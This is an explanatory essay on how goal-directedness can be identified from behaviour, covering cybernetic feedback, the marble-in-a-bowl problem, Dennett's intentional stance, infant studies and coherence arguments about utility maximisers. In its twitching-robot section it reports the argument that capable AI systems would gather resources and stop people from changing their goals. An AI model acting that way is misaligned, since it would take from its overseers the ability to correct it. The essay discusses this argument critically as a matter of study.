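# Goal-directedness as a property of behaviour: the intentional stance and tests of when a policy pursues a goal

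## What does it mean for behaviour to pursue a goal?

Behaviour is goal-directed when it is organised around an outcome that it tends to bring about, as the behaviour of a hunting falcon, a homing missile and a person looking for lost keys appears to be. Philosophers of biology took a strong interest in goal-directedness from the 1940s, when self-steering machines made it hard to reserve talk of goals for living things. Investigators can look for it in two ways, which *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) calls behavioural and mechanistic. A behavioural investigator watches what a system does and tries to work out what it would do in other conditions, while a mechanistic investigator probes its internal states. An advantage of behavioural tests is that the same test can apply to a bird and to a computer program whose internal workings nobody understands.

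Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, took up the question because they worried about harm. A program without a goal can do damage by malfunctioning, but one that pursues an outcome may find another way to reach it when somebody blocks the first. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) call the ability to pursue goals a critical aspect of agency and cite work linking agentic systems to risks that range from the individual to the catastrophic. Some prominent researchers have even proposed building systems that are explicitly not agents. MacDermott and colleagues also give the more everyday example of a content recommender that someone suspects of trying to influence its users' preferences, without knowing in which direction. To act on any of these worries, people need a way to tell whether a system has a goal.

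### A mouse and some cheese

A small example from MacDermott and colleagues illustrates all the basic terms. A mouse sits at the centre of a gridworld, a simulated board on which an agent moves square by square. A block of cheese lies to the mouse's left or right, with equal probability. The mouse observes where the cheese is, moves left or right, and either gets the cheese or doesn't.

The mouse's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each move in each situation. One mouse might always move towards the cheese, another might do so with probability 0.8, and a third might go left whatever it sees. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for the outcomes we suppose the system favours. (It is usually called a reward function when it assigns a number at each step.) Here, getting the cheese could count as +1 and missing it as −1. The mouse that always moves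 towards the cheese then has an average utility of 1. The mouse that does so with probability 0.8 has 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6, and the mouse that always goes left has 0, because the cheese is on the left half the time.

A causal model of the set-up is a diagram with three variables: where the cheese is, which way the mouse moves, and whether it gets the cheese. An arrow runs from the cheese's position to the move, because the mouse sees where the cheese is before moving, and arrows run from both of these to the result. The diagram is useful because it covers interventions, in which somebody sets a variable from outside. If an observer sees a cheese-seeking mouse step to the right, that is good evidence that the cheese is on the right. If the observer instead places the mouse on the right-hand square, its position is no longer evidence of where the cheese is, though it still determines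 whether the mouse eats. An intervention can also change a mechanism, for example by rebuilding the board so that a step to the left carries the mouse to the right.

Someone who asks whether the mouse is really after the cheese may want to know whether it pursues any goal, which goal it pursues, or how strongly it pursues it. People often confuse these questions. Inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring a utility function from behaviour, addresses the second. MacDermott and colleagues address the third, and their score is lower for the mouse that succeeds eight times in ten than for the one that never misses. A mouse that flees the cheese every time does as badly as possible on the utility function above, but it would be odd to conclude that it has no goal. The mouse that always goes left is a harder case. It may like the left-hand square or have a bad leg, and a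 mouse that flipped a coin would also average 0.

A record of behaviour also does not fully determine the policy that produced it. Suppose the cheese happens to land on the left five times running, as it will by chance in about one in 32 series of five trials. The cheese-seeking mouse and the mouse that always goes left will then leave identical records. Their policies already differ during those trials, but only in what each mouse would do in a situation that has not yet come up, and a single trial with the cheese on the right would reveal the difference. This is a problem for every behavioural test, because the claim that a system has a goal is at least partly a claim about its policy, and an observer starts with only a record.

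### Purpose as feedback

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) was an early attempt to define purpose by behaviour. It grew out of war work in which Wiener and Bigelow tried to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell got there (Pickering, *The Birth of Cybernetics*).

Rosenblueth and colleagues describe any object by its inputs and outputs and deliberately leave out its internal structure. Behaviour is active when the object itself supplies the energy for it. Active behaviour is purposeful when it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", where a goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in space or time, to some other object or event. They concede that "may be interpreted" is vague, and they rely largely on examples to clarify it. A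 clock is not purposeful in itself, because although it runs in an orderly way and serves its owner's purposes, its movement is not directed towards a final condition. Nor is a gun, which can serve a purpose but can equally well fire at random, whereas a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is purposeful in itself.

Rosenblueth and colleagues make their proposal more exact by reserving the word "teleological" for behaviour controlled by negative feedback. The gap between the object's present state and the goal controls what the object does next, and signals from the goal restrict movements that would otherwise overshoot it. The old objection to teleology was that it made a later event the cause of an earlier one. Feedback doesn't require this, because a target-seeking torpedo responds at each moment to its present error. They add a further grade for behaviour that involves prediction.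 An amoeba follows the source to which it reacts, while a cat runs towards where the mouse is going to be.

They also describe how feedback can go wrong. A machine that chases a moving light may overshoot, receive a stronger signal, swing back too far, and keep missing the light by more each time. A patient with damage to the cerebellum, asked to lift a glass of water to their mouth, spills it in much the same way. In both cases the goal seems clear, although the system never reaches it.

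"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" says that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, but it also counts as purposeful a snake's strike at a frog, which is too quick to be corrected on the way. The two claims do not quite fit together, though perhaps a signal before the strike is enough. The mouse at the centre of its grid is like the snake, because it looks once and moves once. In a longer version from MacDermott and colleagues, the mouse cannot see the cheese but smells its direction again after each step, so it can use feedback to choose the next one.

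### Many routes to one end

Later writers, chiefly Gerd Sommerhoff, Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel in the 1950s and early 1960s, tried to identify goal-directedness from the pattern of behaviour. They found two features, plasticity and persistence. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) defines a system as plastic with respect to an outcome if it achieves that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths, and as persistent if it compensates for disturbances within a certain range and so stays on course. A falcon's behaviour is plastic because it heads for prey from wherever it is in the field, and persistent because it turns if the prey runs.

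Tugby's *Teleology* sets out Nagel's more precise version of the idea. Some changes to one part of a system would push the system out of a state G if every other part stayed as it was. The system is "directively organized" towards G if, when such a change occurs, the other parts shift so that the system remains in G or heads back to it. A standard example is the system that keeps a mammal's blood at about 90 per cent water. The kidneys take water out, the muscles release it, and a long drink or a heavy sweat alters both rates. Systems can compensate for wider or narrower ranges of changes, so on this account goal-directedness comes in degrees.

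An experimenter can give the mouse the same test on a bigger board by starting it from different squares, putting a wall across its path, or moving the cheese while the mouse is on its way. This requires no theory of the mouse's brain. A designer's intention also doesn't settle whether a machine is pursuing a particular goal. Rosenblueth and Wiener pointed out in 1950 that a weapon could pursue victims whom its makers never meant it to harm.

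### The marble in the bowl

Unfortunately, a marble in a bowl also passes the test of plasticity and persistence. It ends up at the bottom wherever you drop it, which is plasticity, and it rolls back when you flick it, which is persistence. Bedau argues in *Goal-directed systems and the good* that the same problem arises for almost anything that settles into an equilibrium, such as a pendulum, and that nobody thinks such things have goals.

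One could accept the result. Tugby suggests that the marble may be goal-directed to a low degree, since it compensates only for disturbances inside the bowl and will not return if someone takes it out. This keeps the test purely behavioural and ranks the marble well below the missile, but it also makes much of the physical world slightly goal-directed. Nagel found that unacceptable, because a concept that applies to nearly every process no longer distinguishes anything.

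Nagel's remedy was to require that the variables controlling the system be independent. In a steam engine with a Watt governor, a spinning device that adjusts the steam supply to keep the speed steady, no law of nature ties the spread of the governor's arms to the speed of the engine; somebody had to connect them. For the marble in the bowl, the laws of motion fix both the force that displaces it and the force that restores it. Bedau considers several readings of the requirement and, for most of them, describes a system that satisfies it but looks no more purposeful than an ordinary pendulum. A pendulum hung from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature is governed by two independent variables, and a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet beneath it is brought back by two independent forces. Even the marble meets one reading, since breaking the bowl uncouples its forces just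 as dismantling the governor uncouples the engine's.

Requiring negative feedback excludes the marble, which has no sensor and corrects no error. But to apply this requirement, an investigator may have to find out what kind of mechanism produces the behaviour, and the behavioural approach was attractive because it made that unnecessary.

Bedau argues that the marble's behaviour is not goal-directed because it lacks value. On his view, the same marble and bowl would become part of a goal-directed system if they served as a creature's balance organ or as an instrument for checking whether a surface is stable, even though the marble would roll exactly as before. If he is right, motion alone can never show whether a system has a goal. However, his proposal has trouble with the weapon that hunts unintended victims, because it is hard to deny that the weapon is pursuing them, even though it is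 hard to say who benefits. For predicting what a system will do next, the value of its behaviour seems irrelevant, and the ranking by degrees is more useful.

### The empty mousehole

The marble shows that the test counts too many things as goal-directed. Israel Scheffler raised the opposite worry in *Thoughts on teleology* (1958) and later work, that the test excludes goals that are never reached. A dog trapped in a cave paws at a door that never opens, and a cat crouches at a mousehole but no mouse comes out. If plasticity means reaching an outcome by several routes, an animal that never reaches it has not shown plasticity. Nor can a system steer by signals from a target that doesn't exist, yet scientists searching for a nonexistent element are surely pursuing a goal.

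If behaviour can pursue a goal without reaching it, the same behaviour fits too many goals. The crouching cat might be waiting for a mouse or a bird, and it would also go for a bowl of cream within range. Tugby gives the example of his baby son, who must sometimes have cried at night while his parents slept through it. The crying alone is not enough to tell whether he wanted milk or a cuddle.

The difference between a record and a policy helps here. The cat caught nothing, but it would have chased a mouse had one appeared, and perhaps that conditional fact gives it the goal. Tugby collects counterexamples to this kind of proposal. If the cat's owner would have produced some salmon just as the mouse emerged, the cat would have gone to the salmon, although it had been waiting for a mouse. Adding "unless something interferes" means either listing every possible interference or making the empty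 claim that the outcome would occur unless something stopped it. The salmon looks less damaging to a whole policy than to a single conditional, because the policy also covers the many occasions on which nobody brings salmon. Systematic failure is a more serious problem for a policy, because a bird of prey that regularly misses, and wounds where it means to kill, behaves in both real and imagined cases as if wounding were its aim.

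A full description of a cat's policy includes both chasing mice and drinking cream, so it doesn't show which of these a particular crouch at a hole is for. The natural answer is that the cat is after a mouse, because it thinks there is one behind the hole and has no such idea about cream. An observer can test this. The cat should get up if it sees the mouse leave by another exit, but stay at the empty hole if the mouse slips out unseen. Its behaviour would then follow its evidence about the mouse, even when that evidence is out of date.

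In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett combines beliefs and desires in one general principle: a system that has both will act in whatever way it expects to satisfy its desires. Neither beliefs nor desires predict much alone, since a cat that wants mice will crouch only if it expects crouching to help. Different combinations of belief and desire can also explain the same behaviour. A cat that wanted cream and believed that cream came out of mouseholes would crouch in the same spot as a cat that wanted mice. Only its behaviour across many situations can make the cream explanation implausible. The theorists of plasticity and persistence also did not want to appeal to beliefs, because they had hoped to explain purpose without any mental vocabulary.

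Bennett says, for illustration, that a thermostat "wants" the room warmer and "thinks" that closing its switch will make it so. He then denies that it really has beliefs or goals, because everything it does follows one mechanical rule, closing the switch at 66 degrees and opening it at 70. He attributes real beliefs and goals only where a single goal unites behaviour that no single mechanism unites, as in an animal that digs, climbs, swims or keeps perfectly still, all to get food. The marble fails this standard for the same reason as the thermostat. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose intentional stance also attributes beliefs and goals together for the sake of prediction, is more willing to attribute them to thermostats.

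## What is the intentional stance, and which systems does it credit with goals?

The intentional stance is the strategy of predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Daniel Dennett set it out in *Intentional Systems* (1971), defended it at greater length in *True Believers* (1981), and discussed it again in *Intentional Systems Theory* (2007). "Intentional" here refers to the way beliefs and desires are about something, which philosophers call intentionality, rather than to doing things on purpose. An intentional system, in Dennett's terms, is anything whose behaviour people can predict well with this strategy.

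Dennett attributes goals and beliefs together, so he can explain the cat at the empty mousehole by saying that it wants a mouse and wrongly believes one is there. But he has to explain how an observer can work out a system's beliefs and desires from the outside, and why the same method works less well on objects such as furniture.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett's main example in 1971 is a person who is playing chess against a computer and wants to know how it will reply to a move.

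A player taking the physical stance would find out the machine's exact physical state and use the laws of nature to trace how a key press leads to a move. Dennett thinks this would work in principle, but a computer has far too many variables for anyone to do it. People mostly take the physical stance towards a computer when it has broken down and a single physical fact explains why, such as that it isn't plugged in.

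From the design stance, the player ignores the machine's materials and asks what its makers built it to do. With a copy of the program, the player could work out the next move by following the instructions by hand, as long as nothing malfunctions. We predict alarm clocks the same way. We can tell when a clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Dennett also applies the design stance to hearts, kidneys and plants, since he regards natural selection as a designer of sorts.

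According to Dennett, the best chess programs had become too complex by 1971 for even their designers to predict from the design stance. A human opponent did better to take the intentional stance, which means working out the most rational move and expecting the machine to make it. That move depends on the machine's goals (checkmate, winning pieces, defence), the rules of chess, and the machine's information, which might include facts about the opponent, such as a weakness for exchanging knights for bishops.

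The design stance assumes that the machine works as its makers designed it. The intentional stance also assumes that they designed it well, so it is riskier. It can't predict blunders caused by flaws in the program, and it is of limited use to a player who isn't good enough to find the best move. But it requires no knowledge of the program.

The three stances are ways of approaching a system, so different people can take different stances toward the same computer. Its opponent in a game takes the intentional stance, an engineer who wants to improve it takes the design stance, and a repairman takes the physical stance. The opponent will predict the same move by the same calculation whether they speak of the computer's beliefs or, in one of Dennett's alternatives, its "Intentional whatnots".

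### Working out what a system ought to believe and want

"True Believers" describes the intentional stance as a procedure. The observer first decides to treat the system as a rational agent. They then work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then what desires it ought to have. Finally, they predict that it will act to further those desires in light of those beliefs.

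Dennett's rule for beliefs is to attribute to a system all the truths relevant to its interests that its experience has made available. Someone who has spent an hour in a room will know where the door is, but probably not the ratio of people in spectacles to people in trousers, although they could have counted. A false belief needs a special explanation of how it arose, and most of that explanation will consist of true beliefs. A man who wrongly believes that there is a snake on the barstool is right that he seems to see one and that he is in a bar.

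When attributing desires, the observer starts with familiar ones such as survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, then adds desires for whatever the system believes is a good means to those ends. Much more specific desires usually require language. It is hard to imagine what a creature without language could do to justify attributing to it a desire for half a bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy.

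Dennett illustrates the procedure with a mouse that can see a cat waiting at the mousehole on the left and cheese at the one on the right. We therefore take it to believe that the cat and the cheese are there. It needs to eat and stay alive, so we take it to want the cheese and to want to avoid the cat. We predict that it will go right, without knowing anything about its training or its brain.

In another of Dennett's examples, a mouse has learned to take exactly four steps forward and press a bar with its nose to get food. If the experimenter moves the bar an inch further away, a theory that links stimuli to fixed bodily movements implies that the mouse will take four steps and jab its nose into the air, while the intentional stance predicts that it will take a fifth step. Dennett was arguing against the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who hoped to predict behaviour without mentioning beliefs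 or desires. He did not run the experiment, and only experiments can show how far trained animals adjust in this way.

Inferring beliefs and desires from behaviour seems circular. A man's standing under a tree is evidence that he thinks it is raining only if he wants to stay dry, and evidence that he wants to stay dry only if he thinks the tree will shelter him. An observer who could choose both the belief and the desire freely would always find a pair that fitted. Dennett avoids this by attributing the beliefs and desires the system ought to have. What the system has been in a position to learn limits its beliefs, and what it needs limits its desires. An observer can often find out both before seeing what the system does.

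### The lectern that wants to stay put

Dennett's central claim is that being reliably and richly predictable in this way is "all there is" to being a true believer. Having a particular belief or desire means being a system whose most predictive interpretation includes it. On this view, nothing further about the chess computer could show that it only behaves as if it wanted to win.

The claim covers many systems. Dennett says the strategy works on mammals, birds, fish, spiders and even clams, which stay shut until they are convinced that the danger has passed. It also works on apple trees, and some varieties are more cautious than others about concluding that spring has come. An electrician once told him that lightning always wants to find the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking the second best. Dennett admits that the list is mixed and that some of it is metaphor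 or worse. But he declines to separate the real believers from the things it is merely useful to treat as believers, because he thinks the sorting would either never end or end arbitrarily.

Dennett then asks whether his definition excludes anything. Suppose the lectern in his lecture room believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, and the lectern does. If this makes the lectern an intentional system, the definition excludes nothing.

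Dennett replies that the story gives us no predictive power, because we already knew that the lectern would do nothing and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. The philosopher Mark Richard argued that Dennett could not solve the problem. In *Get Real*, Dennett (1994) answers that the intentional stance has no advantage over the physical stance in predicting a lectern, and that one successful prediction counts for very little. With people, we can make as many new predictions as we like, and most of them come out right, "way better than chance".

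The predictions have to differ from one another as well as be numerous, since anyone could predict once a minute for a year that the lectern will stay where it is. If two porters carry the lectern into the corridor, it stays there, whereas an agent that could move and wanted to be in the lecture room would try to get back. Someone could still credit the lectern with a goal by saying that it now believes the corridor to be the centre of civilisation, but that only changes the belief to match the lectern's position.

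### A thermostat with eyes and a fuel budget

A thermostat is a better candidate, because it does different things in different conditions. We might credit it with half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or the boiler is on, and with a desire or two. Dennett thinks even this is too generous. Someone could connect the same control mechanism to other equipment to regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing in the device itself is about heat. The most we can say is that it "believes" that some thing A is too F, and that it will do K if it "wants" A to be less F.

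Suppose engineers improve the device. They give it an eye that can recognise people huddling and shivering, an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. It now also chooses the boiler's fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer, and checks the weather stripping. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs that the device could do without a redesign. Eventually we can't think of any other surroundings in which it would work, and then, Dennett says, we credit it with beliefs about heat and about this particular room.

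Dennett sees no point in this series at which real belief begins, only differences of degree, although the difference between a thermostat and a person is enormous. He also thinks that such rich behaviour severely constrains a system's internal workings, even though his definition doesn't mention them. A device that could do all this would need some kind of internal representation of its surroundings, and an internal state would count as a representation because of the part it plays in regulating behaviour. In reply, philosophers have imagined minds that consist only of a gigantic lookup table.

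Bennett refused to credit the ordinary thermostat with real goals, and he thought that Dennett could easily have agreed. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, he calls his requirement the "unity condition" and says that adopting it would save Dennett from "skidding down to where the thermostats are". Both would probably credit the improved thermostat with goals, because buying fuel and checking the weather stripping have little in common except that they help to keep the room warm. They disagree about the simplest systems, which Dennett credits with a very small amount of belief and desire and Bennett with none.

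### Martians on Wall Street

An engineer can explain a thermostat without mentioning what it wants, and perhaps we describe people in terms of beliefs and desires only because we aren't clever enough to do without them. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised this possibility with Dennett by imagining Martians who understand us as well as we understand thermostats. They see Wall Street as a mass of moving particles and can calculate the Dow Jones average days in advance. If we have beliefs and desires only relative to observers who need to attribute them to us, then we have none relative to the Martians.

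Dennett finds that conclusion intolerable. He says observers are free to take the intentional stance or not, but how well it would work if they did is perfectly objective.

He imagines the Martians watching a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors. They predict exactly how his fingers will move as he dials and how his vocal cords will vibrate. But he could have placed the order with quite different movements, and so could a different broker, and the market would have carried on in the same way. If the Martians don't see this, they are missing a real pattern in the behaviour in front of them. (Dennett later developed the idea in "Real Patterns".)

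In a sequel, a Martian and an Earthling hold a prediction contest. They hear Mrs Gardner answer the telephone, repeat that the caller will be home within the hour with the boss, and ask the caller to pick up some wine on the way. The Earthling predicts that a car will pull up with two people in it, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but he has to calculate everything that happens on the road to reach it, including a near collision at a junction five miles away, so the Earthling's success looks like magic to him.

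Dennett points out a flaw in his own story. A Martian who makes a bet with an Earthling is already treating the Earthling as someone with beliefs and a desire to win, so he can hardly lack those concepts. Dennett concludes that beings who communicate and compete can't avoid taking the intentional stance towards themselves and each other. But the stockbroker's pattern doesn't seem to depend on this. It would be there even if the Martians never spoke to anyone, since it consists in what would have happened if the stockbroker had placed the order in some other way.

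### Why should it work at all?

Dennett says that if astrology turned out to predict some people's lives, we could learn the method from astrologers, but we would still want to know why it worked. The short answer for why the intentional stance works on a thermostat is that engineers made the thermostat easy for people to understand and control. For people and other animals, Dennett's short answer is that natural selection has produced creatures that mostly believe and want what they ought to.

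He had already applied this idea to an imaginary planet in 1971. Its inhabitants look nothing like us and may sense the world by radar or cosmic rays. If we have reason to think they evolved by natural selection, we can find out what threatens and what helps them, and estimate what they need to know and aim for. We can then begin predicting their behaviour without assuming that they share any human tastes.

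The intentional stance assumes that a system is rational, so it can't explain how the system manages to be rational. Dennett compares the use of intentional terms in a theory to a loan of intelligence, which the theorist must eventually repay by describing mechanisms that aren't themselves intelligent.

The appeal to evolution is also open to objection. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, first published in 1981, Stich (2011) points out that natural selection favours useful beliefs, which needn't be true. Suppose an animal falls ill after eating something and then treats every similar food as poisonous. Most of its beliefs about those foods may be false, but where there is plenty else to eat, the mistakes do it little harm and could save its life. Stich adds that an invalid way of reasoning can still usually give the right answer in an animal's normal surroundings. An observer who knew the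 animal's habits could predict its behaviour very well by attributing the false beliefs to it, but would have learned about those beliefs from its history rather than by asking what a rational animal ought to believe.

### Wrong change at the lemonade stand

Stich's main objection concerns human irrationality. Dennett had written that when a prediction fails, we first suppose that the person lacked some information or wanted something else, and only later question their rationality. Stich thinks this is wrong. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives him the wrong change, he concludes that the boy isn't yet good at sums, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or is trying to steal two cents. Psychologists study such errors systematically, and Stich (1985) later defended their work against philosophers who had argued that no experiment could demonstrate irrationality. If beliefs were by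 definition the beliefs of an ideally rational agent, much of this research would make no sense.

Stich concedes that some lapses do make us look for hidden motives. In his example, a factory worker named Otto has memorised an instruction to order an evacuation if the red light flashes. He sees it flash and does nothing. Nobody would accept his explanation that it never occurred to him to give the order. According to Stich, we accept the boy's mistake and not Otto's because we measure other people against ourselves. We can easily imagine getting a sum wrong, but not doing what Otto did.

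Dennett had anticipated some of this in 1971 with the example of poor chess players who make an average of three illegal moves per game without noticing. We would say that they play ordinary chess badly, not that they play a special kind of chess that permits three illegal moves. In the same way, he argues, rationality remains the standard for having beliefs even though everyone falls short of it, and anyone who wants to predict the shortfalls must go back to the design stance or the physical stance.

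By 1981 Dennett was more accommodating. "True Believers" tells the observer to start by assuming perfect rationality and revise downwards as needed. It accepts that in cases such as self-deception, there may be no fact about exactly what the person believes. In another paper from the same period, which Stich quotes, he grants that people learn a great deal from experience about how others go wrong, but insists that this knowledge supplements an underlying framework of rationality.

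The revised view is a much more plausible account of how people predict each other. However, an observer can now also explain away a failed prediction by inventing a flaw in the system's reasoning, just as they could invent a desire for the lectern. The boy's poor arithmetic is a good explanation because it also helps predict how he will deal with his next customer. A flaw that explained only the mistake that suggested it would be no more useful than the desire invented for the lectern.

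Stich also doubts that anyone knows what a system "ought" to believe or want. He asks whether a frog ought to believe that there is an insect to its right, that there is food there, or that something tasty will end up in its mouth if it flicks its tongue, and whether it ought to want as many offspring as possible. The different answers would often predict the same flick of the tongue, which makes it hard to tell from that behaviour which goal the frog has.

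### What infants expect of a jumping circle

People seem to begin reasoning in something like this way before they can talk. In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995) repeatedly showed one-year-olds a computer animation of a small circle jumping over a rectangle to reach a large circle, until the infants lost interest. The experimenters then removed the rectangle and showed two new scenes. In one, the small circle made the same jump with nothing in its way. In the other, it went straight to the large circle, a path the infants had not seen it take.

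Infants tend to look longer at things they don't expect. These infants looked longer at the familiar jump than at the straight path, although the straight path should have surprised them more if they had learned only how the circle moves. A control group first watched the circle make the same jump with the rectangle standing where it blocked nothing, and these infants later looked equally long at both scenes. This makes it unlikely that infants simply find jumping more interesting. The infants in the main group seem to have taken the jump as a means of reaching the large circle, and expected a shorter route once one was open. Later experiments by the same researchers found a similar result in nine-month-olds.

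Later studies found similar results. The review *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action* describes an experiment in which infants of six to eight months looked longer at an inefficient reach than at an efficient one that no human arm could perform. They seemed to care more about whether a movement was efficient than whether it was possible.

It is less clear that the infants were attributing beliefs and desires. Despite the title of the 1995 paper, *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998), which summarises the same group's work, calls the infants' way of interpreting actions "nonmentalistic". Its example is the chicken that crossed the road. We can say that the chicken crossed to get to the other side, or that it wanted to be on the other side, but only the second explanation mentions a state of the chicken's mind. Csibra, a member of the group, argued in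 2003 that infants can attach goals to actions without understanding desires. If so, infants use a simpler relative of Dennett's strategy. They would expect an agent to pursue its goal efficiently given the obstacles, without allowing for the possibility that the agent is mistaken about where the obstacles are.

The experiments also show how easily people see goals. The small circle had no goals, at least in any sense Bennett would accept, because it was a shape on a screen whose movements the animators had chosen.

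### Better than what?

Dennett's test is whether the intentional stance predicts a system well, but he never says how well it must predict. He says the stance works "at least a little bit" even in the worst of his cases. Since he thinks belief and desire come in degrees, he may not have wanted a threshold.

More seriously, Dennett doesn't settle on one baseline for judging the stance's predictions. In "Get Real" he mentions chance, but also argues that the lectern fails because the intentional stance does no better than the physical stance. In "True Believers" he says that, with people, animals and computers, the strategy gives us predictions that we could get by no other method. A system can meet one of these standards and fail another. Someone who supposes that a thermostat wants the room to be warm will predict when it switches on far better than someone who guesses at random, but no better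 than someone who has read the two temperatures off the dial.

The same difficulty arises with the chess computer. Suppose it has thirty legal moves, only six of which have any merit. If the machine chooses one of those six, a player who guesses at random among them has a one in six chance of predicting its move, while a player who guesses among all the legal moves has a one in thirty chance. The intentional stance therefore makes a correct prediction five times as likely as guessing among all the legal moves does, but much less likely than running a copy of the program would.

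The verdict also depends on how detailed the predictions must be. Dennett acknowledges that nobody can predict exactly which shares a trader will buy or which words a politician will use. But we may be very confident that the trader won't buy utilities today, or that the politician will side with the unions. The intentional stance would therefore do badly if tested on the politician's exact words, but might do well if tested on which side the politician will take.

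Accuracy can't be the only criterion either. The Martian and the Earthling made the same prediction about the car, but the Earthling did better because he needed only one side of a telephone conversation, while the Martian had to track everything on the road. If economy also counts, someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a shorter description. A chess player who knows only that the computer is trying to win will mispredict many of its moves. A player with a full printout of the program could predict every move correctly, but might run out of time before working out the first.

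## Why can almost any behaviour be described as pursuing some goal?

It is easy to invent a desire that fits Dennett's lectern, because the lectern does nothing. Inventing a goal for more active behaviour is almost as easy. For example, the mouse that always goes left, wherever the cheese is, can be described as maximising a reward function that gives it 1 each time it goes left and 0 each time it goes right. Always going left is the only optimal policy for this reward function, because a mouse that ever went right would earn less.

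The recipe works for any deterministic policy, meaning one that never leaves a move to chance. If the policy takes action π(s) in situation s, let

R(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and R(s, a) = 0 otherwise.

By this standard, a mouse that seeks cheese is perfectly rational, and so is a mouse that runs away from it, or a chess program that gives away its queen whenever it can. Each has a trivial goal that somebody made to fit the policy after the fact.

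An observer can't use a trivial goal, such as the lectern's wish to stay put, to predict anything new. Someone who has only seen a mouse go left when the cheese was on the left can fill in half of the reward function above, but doesn't know what belongs in the other half.

The recipe needs a small change for policies that cut themselves short. Imagine an agent that could make a hundred moves but walks off a cliff on its third. It earns one point for each move that follows its policy, for a total of 3. An agent that steps back from the edge on the third move misses one point but then collects another 97, for a total of 99, so stepping back earns more than following the policy. To fix this, the reward function can give no points from the first departure onward, which leaves the cautious agent with 2.

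### The twitching robot

Trivial goals matter in AI safety because of an argument that very intelligent machines are bound to pursue goals. The argument begins with circular preferences. Suppose someone prefers Rome to Paris, Paris to Berlin, and Berlin to Rome, and will pay a euro each time to swap a ticket for one they like better. If they start with a ticket to Rome, they will swap it for Berlin, then Paris, then Rome, and end up with the same ticket and three euros less.

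Decision theorists use such examples to defend the theory of expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The best-known result, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, concerns preferences between lotteries, such as an even chance of going to Rome or staying at home. The theorem assumes that the preferences are complete, so that for any two lotteries the person prefers one or is indifferent, and transitive, so that they never run in a circle. It also assumes that mixing the same third lottery into both options doesn't change which one the person prefers, and that no outcome is so good or bad that no change in probability could compensate for it. Anyone who meets all four conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function.

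A machine much cleverer than us would presumably notice its own circular preferences before we did. So, the argument goes, it will look to us like an expected utility maximiser, and such maximisers are dangerous because almost any goal gives them reasons to gather resources and stop people from changing the goal.

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, objects to the last step. His examples are a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always chooses the action whose name begins with the letter A, and an agent that follows a randomly generated table of actions. None of them seems to have a goal, yet each maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever it does at each point in its history and 0 to anything else. Nobody can exploit the robot either, since it is hard to say what would count as a loss for it. Because even the twitching robot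 maximises expected utility, we cannot infer whether a superintelligent machine has goals from the fact that it does so too.

The theorem seems to have lost its force because Shah lets the utility function range over whole histories. The traveller has made a mistake if the outcomes are only tickets, but if they are histories, a Rome ticket after three swaps is a different outcome from a Rome ticket after none, and perhaps the traveller enjoys swapping. In a world without chance, a system brings about one history, and an observer can always put that history at the top of the system's ranking. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives a more ordinary case. Somebody who pays to fly to Paris and then home ends up where they began with less money, but the airline hasn't tricked them, because they wanted a few days in Paris.

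Shah agrees that nobody would build a superintelligent twitching robot. He also expects a machine that maximises a utility function written explicitly into it to be goal-directed most of the time, because such a function has to be fairly simple. But he argues that both claims depend on what people build and how they build it, and don't follow from the theorem.

### What the critics said

Few of the replies dispute the construction. Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, extends it to every object in the universe, since each perfectly maximises the utility function that assigns 1 to the effects it actually has. He thinks the useful question is when to model something as a maximiser. When doing so is a good idea, he thinks, its behaviour will seem goal-directed, at least to the modeller. This is close to Dennett's answer about the lectern.

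Another reply is to let utility depend only on the state of the world at a given time, and not on the actions that led there. The robot's twitching then no longer counts as pursuing a goal, unless the twitches change the world in some way that the robot might favour. Shah had considered this and said there was no reason to assume an AI system would have preferences of that kind. There may well be a reason, since people usually train AI systems by rewarding results. But this is again a fact about training, so it fills the gap Shah pointed out rather than showing that he was wrong to see one.

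Grace objects instead that coherence could still make some behaviour much more likely, even though Shah shows that it doesn't rule any out. She also distinguishes looking coherent from being coherent. In her example, two couples are sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to sit there. The other is stuck because one of them wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second couple will probably drive off once their argument is over. Similarly, a twitching creature with conflicting preferences may revise them if it can, and then stop twitching. Grace guesses that such revisions usually make a creature more goal-directed, because it no longer wastes effort working against itself.

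She admits that nobody knows how strong this pressure is, and that hundreds of thousands of years have not made human beings coherent. Her reply also depends on what happens inside the creature. Shah's argument still applies to someone who sees only the behaviour, who cannot tell a contented twitcher from a conflicted one until that behaviour changes.

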